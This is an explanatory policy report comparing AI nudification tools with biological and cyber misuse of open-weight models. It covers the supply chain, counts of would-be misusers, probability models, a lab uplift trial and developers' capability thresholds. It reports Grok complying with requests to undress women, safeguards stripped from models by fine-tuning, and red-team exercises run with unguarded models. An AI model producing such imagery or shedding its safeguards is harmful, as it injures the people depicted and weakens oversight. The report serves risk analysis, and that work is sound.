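# What nudification can and cannot teach about biological and cyber misuse of released AI models

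## What is nudification, and which dangers is it compared with?

Nudification is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to turn ordinary photographs of a real person into nude or sexual images without that person's consent. These images are a form of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means sexual pictures or videos of someone, real or synthetic, made or shared without their permission. Because a portrait from a social media page or a school yearbook is enough, almost anyone whose face appears online is a possible target.

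The tools are easy to find and widely used. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that works on online harm, counted 181 websites that offered the service in March 2026. Together the sites drew an average of 40.1 million unique visitors a month over the preceding winter. Not every visitor makes an image, and someone who tries three sites may count three times. But the study covered only sites that an ordinary search engine turns up, so the total leaves out tools that run inside messaging apps.

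Nudification gravely harms its victims, most of whom are women and girls. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) lists psychological, physical, financial and reputational injury, and describes victims who withdraw from online life for fear of harassment. Users often intend this harm. The Institute's researchers read discussions on more than 30 platforms and found users asking for images of girlfriends, former partners, sisters and cousins. One wanted pictures of a teacher to put her job at risk. If the person in the photograph is a child, the output is child sexual abuse material.

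### Open weights, hosted models and adapters

A generative AI model is a program that produces text, images, audio or video. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which its developer adjusts by training the model on examples. Whether the developer publishes the weights matters most for misuse. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose weights are published, run it on their own hardware and alter it. The developer of a hosted model (many authors write "closed-weight") keeps the weights private, and users reach the model only by sending requests to the operator's computers through a website, an app or a programming interface.

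The operator of a hosted model can monitor requests, refuse them, close accounts and change the model quickly. Around the turn of 2026, many users of the social network X replied to women's photographs by telling Grok, a hosted chatbot that xAI built into the site, to undress them. xAI restricted access to paying users on 9 January and added further blocks on 14 January. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue still counted more than 15,000 such requests in March, but by then Grok appeared to have stopped complying. Hosting did not prevent the abuse, but it left one company able to stop it.

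Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people can use, tamper with and share open-weight models without limit, and that in general no one can monitor these models centrally. They also see benefits, because independent researchers can study the models directly and control over a powerful technology does not stay with a few companies.

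Alteration mostly means fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data to change what it does. The technique is ordinary, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, gives the example of a developer training a general model further on radiological images. Fine-tuning can also teach an image generator to produce sexual images. A variant that needs fewer resources leaves the original model as it is and adds an adapter, a small file that supplies a new subject or skill. Most adapters are made with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. According to the Institute, a user needs only a handful of photographs to make one that reproduces a particular person's face or body.

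Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. A developer can filter the training data so the model never learns the dangerous material, train the model to refuse certain requests, or attach a separate program that blocks harmful inputs and outputs.

### From developer to customer

Several parties stand between the laboratory that trains a model and the person who uploads a photograph. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) maps this chain for synthetic video and gives an order-of-magnitude estimate of the number of actors at each stage. The chain is the same for image tools.

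Nudification starts with one of tens of developers, which gathers data, trains a general-purpose image or video model and publishes the weights. This is the expensive step. Bengio and colleagues say the first stage of training for the leading general-purpose models takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. An image generator needs less computing power, but still more than a hobbyist could pay for. The resulting model can make a realistic picture of nearly anything, often including naked bodies, because developers commonly train on huge collections of images from the web, which contain pornography and, in some cases, child sexual abuse material.

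Next, a model-sharing platform such as Hugging Face or Civitai stores the files and makes them easy to find and download. There are again only tens of these platforms. Some also provide training tools, and Civitai reported that its users trained 446,000 adapters on the site in 2024, for subjects of every kind.

Modifiers come third and number in the thousands. They download a general model, specialise it by fine-tuning or with an adapter, and upload the result for others, who may modify it again. The Institute cites research that found nearly 35,000 downloadable models, all from late 2022 or later, designed to reproduce the likeness of real people.

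An operator then takes a suitable model and wraps it in a website, app or chat bot with an upload button and a way to pay. Kamachee and colleagues estimate that there are hundreds of such applications, which is consistent with the Institute's count of 181 websites. There are fewer businesses than websites. The Institute's researchers looked closely at 28 of the sites and found at least 12 clusters of web addresses that seemed to share an operator. Operators sell convenience and add little technical capability. They usually offer a few free images, then charge for credits or a subscription of about $10 to $20 a month.

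The customers come last, and there are millions of them. A customer uploads a photograph and gets the result within minutes, without needing any technical skill or knowledge of which model produced it.

A few experts do the difficult technical work once and everyone further down the chain reuses it, so a small number of developers can enable many abusers. This is also why Kamachee and colleagues call developers and platforms the "critical bottlenecks" of the chain. Some abusers can bypass the operator, however. Someone with enough skill can download a model and run it at home, where no company sees the request. Others use a general-purpose hosted product, such as Grok, and need no open-weight model. The chain also depends on services that make no images. Ding and colleagues sort the technologies involved into 11 categories, including training datasets, search engines, advertising networks,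 app stores, hosting companies and payment processors.

The chain took about eight years to reach its present form. In December 2017, Reddit users used a face-swap model to put women celebrities into sexual images, and Reddit banned their forum in February 2018. The app DeepNude followed in 2019. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, a hosted image generator, in April 2022, and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a comparable model with open weights, that August. By September 2023, the analysis firm Graphika counted 34 providers of synthetic NCII with more than 24 million unique visitors in a month. Open-weight video generators approached the same threshold in 2025, the Grok episode began that December, and the Institute counted 181 sites in March 2026.

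### The graver dangers

Nudification is compared with biological and chemical weapons and with cyberattacks. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications policy, examined two risks to public safety in its report on powerful models with widely available weights. One was that non-experts might more easily design, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other was automated hacking, in which a model finds weaknesses in software and exploits them across many targets. Bengio and colleagues likewise treat cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks, as kinds of malicious use separate from AI-generated criminal content, in which they include intimate imagery.

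In this report, "higher-stakes" (for biological and cyber misuse) and "lower-stakes" (for nudification) refer only to how many people a single act can kill or injure. An act of nudification usually has one direct victim, while an engineered pathogen that spreads from person to person could have millions. The terms do not rank the suffering of individual victims or imply that nudification matters little.

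The three dangers differ in evidence as well as in stakes. Bengio and colleagues regard the harm from synthetic intimate imagery as well documented, though they add that systematic data on its prevalence and severity is scarce. On cyber attack, they report growing evidence, much of it from AI companies' own security analyses, that criminals and groups with links to states use AI tools in real operations. They have no comparable record for biological weapons, but they report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out, from tests before release, that the models would give novices meaningful help. That uncertainty is a reason for caution, but we can infer little from it about how likely an attack is.

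Two measures help with such comparisons. Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other available tools. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing technology already allows. Both are fairly easy to see for nudification, because making a convincing fake took skill and time before 2022 and afterwards only required uploading a photo. Researchers are still trying to measure them for biology. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists uplift studies and workable thresholds for unacceptable risk among its priorities for biological and chemical security. It describes the science on image-based abuse as comparatively mature, and says the difficult parts are common standards, adoption, and safeguards that people cannot easily remove. If that is right,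 the problem with nudification is largely that companies did not adopt known countermeasures, while it is less clear that such countermeasures exist yet for biology.

### Why people cite nudification as a precedent

People who worry about released models do not want to wait for the event they most fear, which has not yet happened. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for proof may leave the public exposed. Nudification offers a partial way out because this misuse of released models has already happened at scale, with victims and years of documentation.

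In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Stephen Casper (2025) described non-consensual deepfakes, including those of children, as one of the first areas of "truly widespread and truly devastating" impact from AI. He went from the perpetrators' preference for open models to how to make such models safe in general, and his main example of a promising method was removing biohazard material from training data. Casper and colleagues take the same step in the written agenda on open-weight risks that he drew on. They describe a "growing precedent" for people fine-tuning open models and sharing them specifically for harmful uses. They start with altered image generators, which have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and go on to text models tuned for malicious tasks.

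Kamachee and colleagues used the history of image generators after 2022 to argue that open-weight video models would follow the same course, and early signs support them. They cite the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, which reported in January 2026 that its discoveries of photorealistic AI videos of such abuse had risen more than 260-fold between 2024 and 2025. The starting number must have been very small, and discoveries depend partly on how hard people look, but the upward trend is hard to dispute. Video differs little from images here, because the customers, platforms and motive are the same, and in both cases the model's output is itself the abusive material. By contrast, making a weapon takes more than downloading a model, and far fewer people want one.

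The argument comes largely from a small group of people. Casper gave the talk and co-wrote both the video study and the agenda on open-weight risks, so the three works are not independent evidence, though that does not make him wrong.

### The proposed lessons

Arguments from nudification to graver misuse rest on five claims, each of which describes nudification itself reasonably well.

- A release cannot be undone. A developer who regrets publishing a model can stop offering it, which makes it harder to get. Casper and colleagues see no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already hold.

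- Safeguards soon come off. The usual example is the content filter that came with Stable Diffusion, which users could simply switch off. Casper and colleagues go further and hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, so that the most a developer can do is make the work laborious.

- Control falls to intermediaries. Once the weights are public the developer has little left to control, and the task passes to model-sharing platforms, app stores, payment companies and web hosts. Kamachee and colleagues argue that obstacles at these points reduce harm even though determined people get past them. In biology the likeliest counterparts are the companies that make DNA to order, and the Singapore agenda calls for worldwide screening of the orders they receive.

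- Communities form around the capability. Within months of Stable Diffusion's release, according to Kamachee and colleagues, groups had sprung up to trade specialised versions and advice. The Institute's researchers found people who made images for strangers and said they did it for the group's approval. Whether a dangerous pathogen or a hacking tool would attract hobbyists in the same way is an open question.

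- Law arrives late. In April 2025 Arkansas enacted a statute that lets its attorney general sue the developer of an image generator that lacked reasonable safeguards and that someone used to make deepfakes. Stable Diffusion had by then been public for more than two and a half years. Even the laws that exist can be vague: Ding and colleagues, who reviewed 63 state laws in the United States, point to several that make it a crime to create such images without defining clearly who along the chain counts as the creator.

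## How many people want to misuse a model, and does the number matter?

All five claims come from nudification, which has millions of customers, while biological weapons have no comparable market. This difference affects how harm adds up, and therefore what a safeguard must achieve. The counts for both are rough, and their errors are in different directions.

### The market for nudification

Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 websites by running a standard set of terms through three search engines, following links and collecting addresses from social media posts. They checked each site by hand. Together the sites had 40.1 million monthly visitors, more than 9 million of whom went to the busiest one. The ten busiest received 161 million visits in the three months to February 2026. More than half of those visits came from people who went straight to the address, which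 suggests many were returning customers.

These figures are estimates from SimilarWeb, a company that models web traffic, which had no data for 21 of the sites. The list also includes face-swap tools and general image and clothing editors that lacked safeguards against sexual use, so some visitors must have come for other reasons. Other counts are lower. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reported just over 10 million visits to ten leading nudification sites in October 2025, about a fifth of the monthly rate for the Institute's top ten that winter. Growth may explain part of the gap, but the choice of sites probably explains more. An earlier survey by the Institute, *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, found 31 sites with 20.7 million visits in May 2025.

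The totals leave out the bots inside messaging apps, phone apps that users have downloaded hundreds of millions of times, and people who run a model at home. It is hard to say whether the errors cancel, but demand is in the millions either way. If only one in forty of the 40 million visitors in the Institute's total made an image, that would still be about a million people a month.

### People who have sought biological and chemical weapons

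In *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (1998, revised 2001), Carus searched open sources for every case since 1900 in which someone used, acquired, threatened to use or took an interest in a biological agent. He found 269 alleged cases. Terrorists featured in 54 of them, and the evidence supported 27. In eight cases the group obtained an agent, and five groups used one or tried to. The only group known to have hurt anybody was the Rajneeshee cult, whose members contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella in 1984 to keep local people from voting. An estimated 751 people fell ill and none died. Across terrorists, criminals and unidentified perpetrators, 137 of the 180 confirmed cases were threats or hoaxes, so far more people tried to frighten others with a biological agent than obtained one.

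*Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) includes a later count with a wider scope. It describes three databases on non-state actors and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, maintained by a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland. One lists 593 events with a known or possible ideological motive between 1990 and 2024, including plots that never became attacks. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempts, 28 of which used a biological agent. Since 2011, every biological attack or attempt on the list has used a toxin, which is a poison made by a living thing and does not spread from one victim to the next. The attacks, most of them chemical, killed at least 546 people in total over the 35 years.

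Another of the databases lists 541 individuals with ideological or criminal motives from 1932 to 2024. Of these, 245 sought biological agents, which were toxins in slightly over half of the cases. By comparison, the busiest nudification site draws more than 200 visitors a minute, by the Institute's figures.

The two numbers are not quite comparable. Visiting a website takes little effort, whereas a person usually enters Binder's database because the police or the press found out what they were doing. The compilers used only public sources, left out unidentified perpetrators, and suspect that a third of the names come from the United States mainly because its courts are relatively open. Someone who thought about a pathogen for a week and gave up would not appear in the database. But even if the true number of seekers were a thousand times higher, it would be far below one month's traffic to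 that site.

Most of the people on these lists had modest aims. FFI, the Norwegian defence research establishment, applied stricter criteria to an earlier database and found 41 serious attempts by terrorists and rebels to acquire or use such weapons. Carus confirmed at least two groups that wanted deaths on a huge scale, R.I.S.E. and Aum Shinrikyo. The two founders of R.I.S.E. hoped to kill most of the human race so that it could start again.

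Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, had about 50,000 members, according to *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* (1996), and Carus compares its resources to those of some governments. On 20 March 1995, its members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo underground. Thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* puts the potential toll in the tens of thousands if the sarin had been purer and the release method less crude.

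The cult also ran a biological programme, the most extensive that anyone has uncovered outside a state, and it failed. Members tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, but Carus found no evidence that they had managed to produce either. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues added much of the detail by interviewing former leaders for a 2011 report from the think tank CNAS. Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo’s biological weapons efforts*, concludes that repeated failure did not put the cult off. The case therefore suggests that money and trained staff were not enough to make a biological weapon in the early 1990s, but also that a group that really wanted one kept trying.

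### Cybercriminals

Cybercriminals fall between the two in number, though there seems to be no reliable count of them. One person may use many aliases, one gang may employ dozens of people, and customers who rent criminal tools may commit a single offence and stop.

Cybercrime also varies more than nudification or biological misuse. Mass fraud resembles nudification in having many offenders, many victims and a modest loss in most cases. NTIA judged in 2024 that released models might help most with this kind of crime in the near term, because they can write convincing phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. It also warned that open models might increase the volume of attacks beyond what the police could handle. Shutting down a hospital network or a power grid has usually taken a skilled team, and there are far fewer such teams than fraudsters. NTIA doubted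 that established hackers would rebuild their methods around open models when their existing tools worked. That judgment is two years old and rests on much weaker models, but the distinction between high-volume crime and rare, skilled attacks is still useful.

### How numbers and skill combine

Suppose N people attempt something harmful and each succeeds with probability p. The expected number of successes is N × p. Each person fails with probability 1 − p, so if the attempts are independent, the chance that everybody fails is (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

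The numbers below are invented. They show how the formulas behave and are not estimates of any real risk.

| People trying (N) | Chance that each succeeds (p) | Expected successes (N × p) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 500,000 | effectively 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 25% | 250,000 | effectively 100% |

If the million are nudification customers who each try to make an image of one person, a measure that halves their chance of success from 50% to 25% spares 250,000 people. No measure is likely to prevent every case, since about ten customers would still succeed even if safeguards cut that chance to one in 100,000. The number of victims should therefore guide policy here, rather than the chance of at least one case.

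If the fifty were people who wanted to release a pathogen, most likely nobody would succeed at either value of p, but the chance of a success would be almost twice as high at the higher value. If one success killed a million people, which is also an invented figure, the expected death toll would be 50,000 at the lower value and 100,000 at the higher. An outside observer would struggle to tell which value was true, because a year without a successful release is the most likely result at both. With nudification, a doubling of p would show up in the number of victims within months.

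The calculations so far use the same p for every person. That is a fair approximation for nudification, because a website gives skilled and unskilled customers much the same result. If a hundred experts who never failed joined the million customers in the table, they would add a hundred victims to 500,000, so the total harm depends almost entirely on average users.

In biology, people's chances of success are likely to differ enormously. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 49 of the fifty each have a 0.01% chance and the last, a trained microbiologist, has a 5% chance. The chance of at least one success is then about 5.5%, and the microbiologist accounts for more than nine-tenths of it. Doubling the chances of all 49 novices raises the total only to 5.9%, whereas doubling the microbiologist's chance raises it to 10.4%. A safeguard that stopped every novice but not the microbiologist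 would lower the risk only from 5.5% to 5%, whereas one that stopped the same share of nudification customers, 98%, would be a major success.

This result depends on skill staying unequal. If a model raised each novice's chance from 0.01% to 1%, the chance of at least one success would rise to about 42%, and novices would account for most of it. Much of the argument about AI and biology is over whether a model helps skilled people a little or helps unskilled people enough that their numbers matter. In 2025, some companies added safeguards against the second possibility because they could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

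The formula also makes two important simplifications, treating attempts as independent and leaving out time. Fifty people who follow the same mistaken advice from the same AI model will tend to fail together, which makes at least one success less likely than the formula implies. If one person succeeds and publishes the method, everyone who comes later has a better chance. If fifty new people tried every year, each with a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one success over ten years would be about 39%.

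### Is low demand reassuring?

The historical record is somewhat reassuring. After the Tokyo attack and the 2001 anthrax letters to US politicians and news organisations, several prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) is sceptical of those forecasts, and Binder's count of deaths supports that view. His figures also show ideological events falling since about 2000, with no more than ten in any year since 2017. Lauren Pinson of START, the consortium behind the databases, compared formal terrorist organisations with lone actors and small cells across 458 cases from 1990 to 2011, and said the perpetrators "hardly demonstrate the behavior of the super-empowered individual of our nightmares".

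Anyone who wants to kill also has easier ways to do it. Binder lists 32 plots that the plotters abandoned, and in at least 12 cases they went on to plan a conventional attack. One couple in Britain switched from ricin to explosives.

But this evidence mostly describes people who did not have a capable AI system to consult. Some of them presumably gave up because the project looked hopeless. A chatbot that patiently answers every question could make it look feasible, which would increase N even if p stayed the same. Doubling N raises the overall risk about as much as doubling p. In the example above, a hundred people with a 0.1% chance each produce the same 9.5% as fifty people with a 0.2% chance each.

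There is some sign of this in conventional violence. The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* reports that the Global Network on Extremism and Technology has documented at least five lone extremists who consulted chatbots before attacks, in Singapore, Israel, Florida, Nevada and Finland. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* reports that police in Montreal arrested a teenager in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that he had used AI in the planning. Professionals who assess threats of violence told Mother Jones, for *The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence* (2026), that high-risk cases involving chatbots were becoming more common. One said that technical answers gave people planning attacks "a feeling of power".

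This evidence is suggestive at best. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so some attackers would have used them even if the technology had no effect on violence. One professional whom Mother Jones interviewed similarly said that a shooter's motives are complex and that individual examples do not prove that chatbots cause attacks. None of the cases these accounts describe in detail involved a pathogen, and someone with a gun may be no more likely than anyone else to try microbiology.

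The effect of a larger N also depends on who joins. Someone who gains confidence without ability will probably fail, and may alert the police by trying to buy materials. If that person would otherwise have carried out a shooting, the failed attempt could save lives. Binder raises the related possibility that a government might sometimes do better not to push plotters from a chemical or biological plan to a conventional one. This reasoning is less reassuring about a group such as Aum Shinrikyo, which had enough money to continue after its failures and killed people with a chemical weapon even though its biological work was unsuccessful.

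The counts also concentrate on terrorists and criminals, so they provide little information about states. Carus included 20 alleged cases of covert state activity and thought the evidence compelling in 11. Governments have run far larger programmes than any terrorist group. The United States produced biological weapons until 1969, the Soviet Union worked on agents against crops and animals, and Iraq admitted developing at least one crop disease as a weapon in the 1980s. A state has its own laboratories and scientists, so its chance of success is high with or without a downloadable model. Fear of retaliation and international opinion restrain it more than lack of knowledge does, and the number of would-be terrorists doesn't help predict whether that restraint will hold.

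Insiders have a similar advantage on a smaller scale. Binder concludes that sophisticated work with biological agents by non-state actors is extremely uncommon and confined to crimes involving insiders, people whose jobs give them access to materials or facilities. The FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, although some scientists have questioned the evidence. In the model's terms, such a person is the microbiologist among the fifty, and already has most of what an AI system could offer. Making an AI model harder to misuse would do little to stop them, while vetting staff and tracking dangerous cultures would do more.

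## What must a misuser still do after getting the model?

Most people who download a capable AI model lack the equipment, cultures and years of practice that someone in a biodefence laboratory already has. How much this holds back a misuser depends on what the model produces and how much work is still needed to cause the intended harm with it.

### From output to harm

The image a nudification model produces is itself harmful. Causing further harm takes one more unskilled act, such as posting the image in a group chat or threatening to.

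A would-be bioterrorist who gets advice from a language model must still acquire a pathogen or toxin, do the laboratory work, scale up production and release the agent, and the project can fail at any of these stages. NTIA noted in 2024 that information may not be the highest barrier, because physically producing the agent takes expertise and laboratory equipment. The agency also found that no model then available offered uplift over what people could find on the internet. Later models have made that finding out of date, but their users must still complete the physical stages.

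| | Nudification | Biological weapon | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model produces | The abusive image | Advice, plans and designs | Code, messages and sometimes actions on a network |
| What the misuser must obtain | A photograph | An agent, equipment and somewhere to work | A computer and a way into the target |
| Skilled work that remains | Almost none | Laboratory work and scale-up | Getting in and staying in, which software can partly do |
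| Last step | Sharing a file, if the user wants to | Release | Theft, extortion or disruption |
| Cost of a failed attempt | Minutes | Often weeks, sometimes with no clear cause | Little, apart from the risk of detection |

The physical stages also limit how much one person's work can help others. An expert could share written instructions for a biological weapon as easily as a hobbyist shares an adapted image model, but each person who followed them would have to repeat the laboratory work. The exception comes at the end, because a pathogen that spreads from person to person copies itself after a single successful release.

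In the earlier calculation, p was one person's chance of success. If a project has four stages, p is the chance of passing the first, multiplied by the chance of passing each later stage once the person has reached it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each chance is 30%. Then p is about 0.8%. A model that guaranteed success at the first stage but didn't help with the others would raise p to 2.7%. If the project had only one stage, as nudification does, the same model would raise p from 30% to 100%.

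A model that helped a little at every stage could raise p more than one that helped perfectly at a single stage. If it raised each chance from 30% to 45%, p would reach 4.1%, about five times its starting value. The main disagreement about AI and biological weapons is therefore whether advice on a screen helps with work that people do by hand.

### The case that skill limits biological weapons

People who doubt that the model helps much usually point to tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put in writing. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written by Jia, Bostock and Mak for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes three kinds that earlier researchers had distinguished. The first is expert judgment that a specialist could write down but usually has not, the second is muscle memory, and the third is knowledge spread across a group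 whose members each know part of how the work gets done.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley sets out the argument at length in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which draws on the Soviet programme among others. The Soviet Union had money and thousands of scientists. In her account, it still needed experienced people as well as written protocols to move production of an anthrax weapon from one site to another. Secrecy made matters worse by keeping colleagues from sharing what they knew.

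Aum Shinrikyo's failed biological programme seems to fit this pattern, but we can't tell from the failure which kind of knowledge was missing. A chatbot would have helped little if members lacked hands-on skill, but a good adviser might have helped a great deal if they made poor choices and had nobody to point out the mistakes. Several people who work on biological risks mentioned the cult to The Irish Times (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026) because they fear that AI tools could lower the barriers for groups like it.

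Jia and colleagues object that the phrase "tacit knowledge" covers both easy and hard skills. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, that running a protocol in the right order and recognising common failures take weeks to months, and that diagnosing a failure no document describes takes years. They add that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that some 7,500 students a year enter a competition to engineer biological systems. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills, so inexperience is weak protection.

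The degree figures show that many people can learn laboratory work, but most of those people had teachers, working equipment and no reason to hide. The figures are weaker evidence about whether someone could learn it alone and in secret. They still suggest that many people have basic training, which matters if a model's advice mainly helps people who already have some.

### A trial with 153 beginners

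The best direct evidence comes from a randomised controlled trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten participants or fewer. This trial had 153 participants and ran for eight weeks between June and August 2025, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. No participant had more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields.

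All participants received four hours of training in how to use AI models. A statistician from outside the team then randomly assigned 77 to a group with AI models and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, turned off. In the internet group, firewalls blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search engines.

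Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks, which together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The investigators used a stand-in virus of a type common in gene therapy research. They set goals without giving protocols, so participants had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant items. One task was a preliminary test of handling small volumes of liquid, and another was a measurement exercise. The other three, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, formed the core sequence. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had submitted them.

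Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The groups did not differ significantly on any single task either, though the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly all the sessions, that gap was wider and statistically significant (79.7% compared with 62.5%). The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

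Hong and colleagues then broke the tasks into smaller steps and monitored 22 of them. A larger share of the AI group completed the step in 21 cases. Because so few people finished the tasks, they also pooled the results of all five in a statistical model, which estimated that AI would multiply a beginner's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42. Under the model, there was a 95% probability that the true value lay between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. The estimated probability that AI improved the chance of success was 85.5%.

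### What nine completions can show

Four people in the AI group finished, against five in the other group, so the result depends on very few people. If two more in the AI group had finished, its completion rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's 6.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting success to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

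Far fewer participants completed the core sequence than planned. The investigators had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would do so, while experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) expected 12% and 27%. At the rates that occurred, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

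AI may therefore have made a difference in the trial, but a very large effect is unlikely for these models and users, because both the direct comparison and the pooled estimate have an upper limit of about 2.6. The pooled estimate is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, because the investigators turned to it after seeing how few people had finished. Its gain of 1.42 is also for a typical task and can't be multiplied across stages. For the whole core sequence, the same statistical model gives 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

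A trial like this is also badly suited to the small probabilities that matter most for terrorism. If each of 77 people had the 0.1% chance of success used in the earlier example, the expected number of successes would be less than 0.1. No affordable trial could detect a doubling of that chance, so investigators have to study easier tasks and hope that the ratio carries over to harder ones.

The test was easier than real misuse in some ways and harder in others. Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine them into one project. A real plotter would face all of that while trying not to attract attention. But participants had at most 156 hours and could not study the tasks outside sessions, whereas a committed group might work for years. Four in ten of the AI group also never uploaded an image,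 although showing a model what has gone wrong is one of the more useful things a beginner can do.

The trial also gave a baseline for what beginners can do with the internet alone. A co-author, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that several people lowered their estimates of current risk after seeing the results. But the same post explains that a company can operate a hosted model while a trial runs and tighten its safeguards if the result is bad. This approach doesn't work for open-weight models, because nobody can roll back their release.

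### Was the missing ingredient skill or good advice?

The pattern of failures in the trial does not fit very well with the claim that tacit knowledge protects us. Growing cells depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to struggle with it, but more than half of the internet group succeeded. Far fewer people succeeded at assembling DNA, which begins with a problem that someone can solve entirely on a computer.

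Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, reviewed the AI group's transcripts and laboratory notebooks for that task. According to the original coding, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Twelve succeeded, which suggested that the other 44 had failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct. According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their final attempt and four more chose the wrong method, leaving 29 of the 60 who could have succeeded. This puts the success rate at 41%, compared with 21% on the original count.

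Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models gave bad advice where good advice was possible, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. If so, repeating the trial with those models could find greater uplift. The 41% is probably an upper limit, as they acknowledge, because the people who chose correctly may have been more careful, and those who chose wrongly might also have failed at the lab work.

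Some of the evidence still suggests that practical skill is a barrier. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach sterile technique better than text. People with AI also became less convinced of its value over the weeks. No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so we do not know how much the result would change with better advice.

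### Test scores and developers' findings

By early 2025, models were already doing extremely well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR. The trial participants had o3, but about one in twenty finished. This may be partly because experts write test questions in precise technical terms, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

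Results also depend on the form of the test. Models' accuracy was 26% to 46% lower on *LABBench2* (2026), which uses open-ended answers and more realistic research tasks, than on its predecessor. Beginners do better on a computer than at the bench, but they start from a low level. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, examines a trial whose headline result was that AI made novices about four times as accurate on biology questions. Their accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, and they did no laboratory work.

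Developers' own findings became more worrying in 2026. In June, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the tests of the new model. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then deploy, a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. The higher one concerns new weapons, and a model crosses it if it can substitute for the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit.

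Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold, though it says it is hard to be certain. It concluded that the model does not cross the higher threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Two of its exercises are directly relevant to the remaining steps.

In one exercise, five teams used a version of the model without its usual safeguards to plan a catastrophic biological attack on paper. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, an operations expert and a skilled user of AI. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least in acquisition and production. Assessors stress-tested the plans and found critical gaps in every one. Reviewers in related tests found that the model's designs tended to be too complicated, that its estimates of how laboratory failures add up were too low, and that some of its errors would have been catastrophic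 if nobody had caught them.

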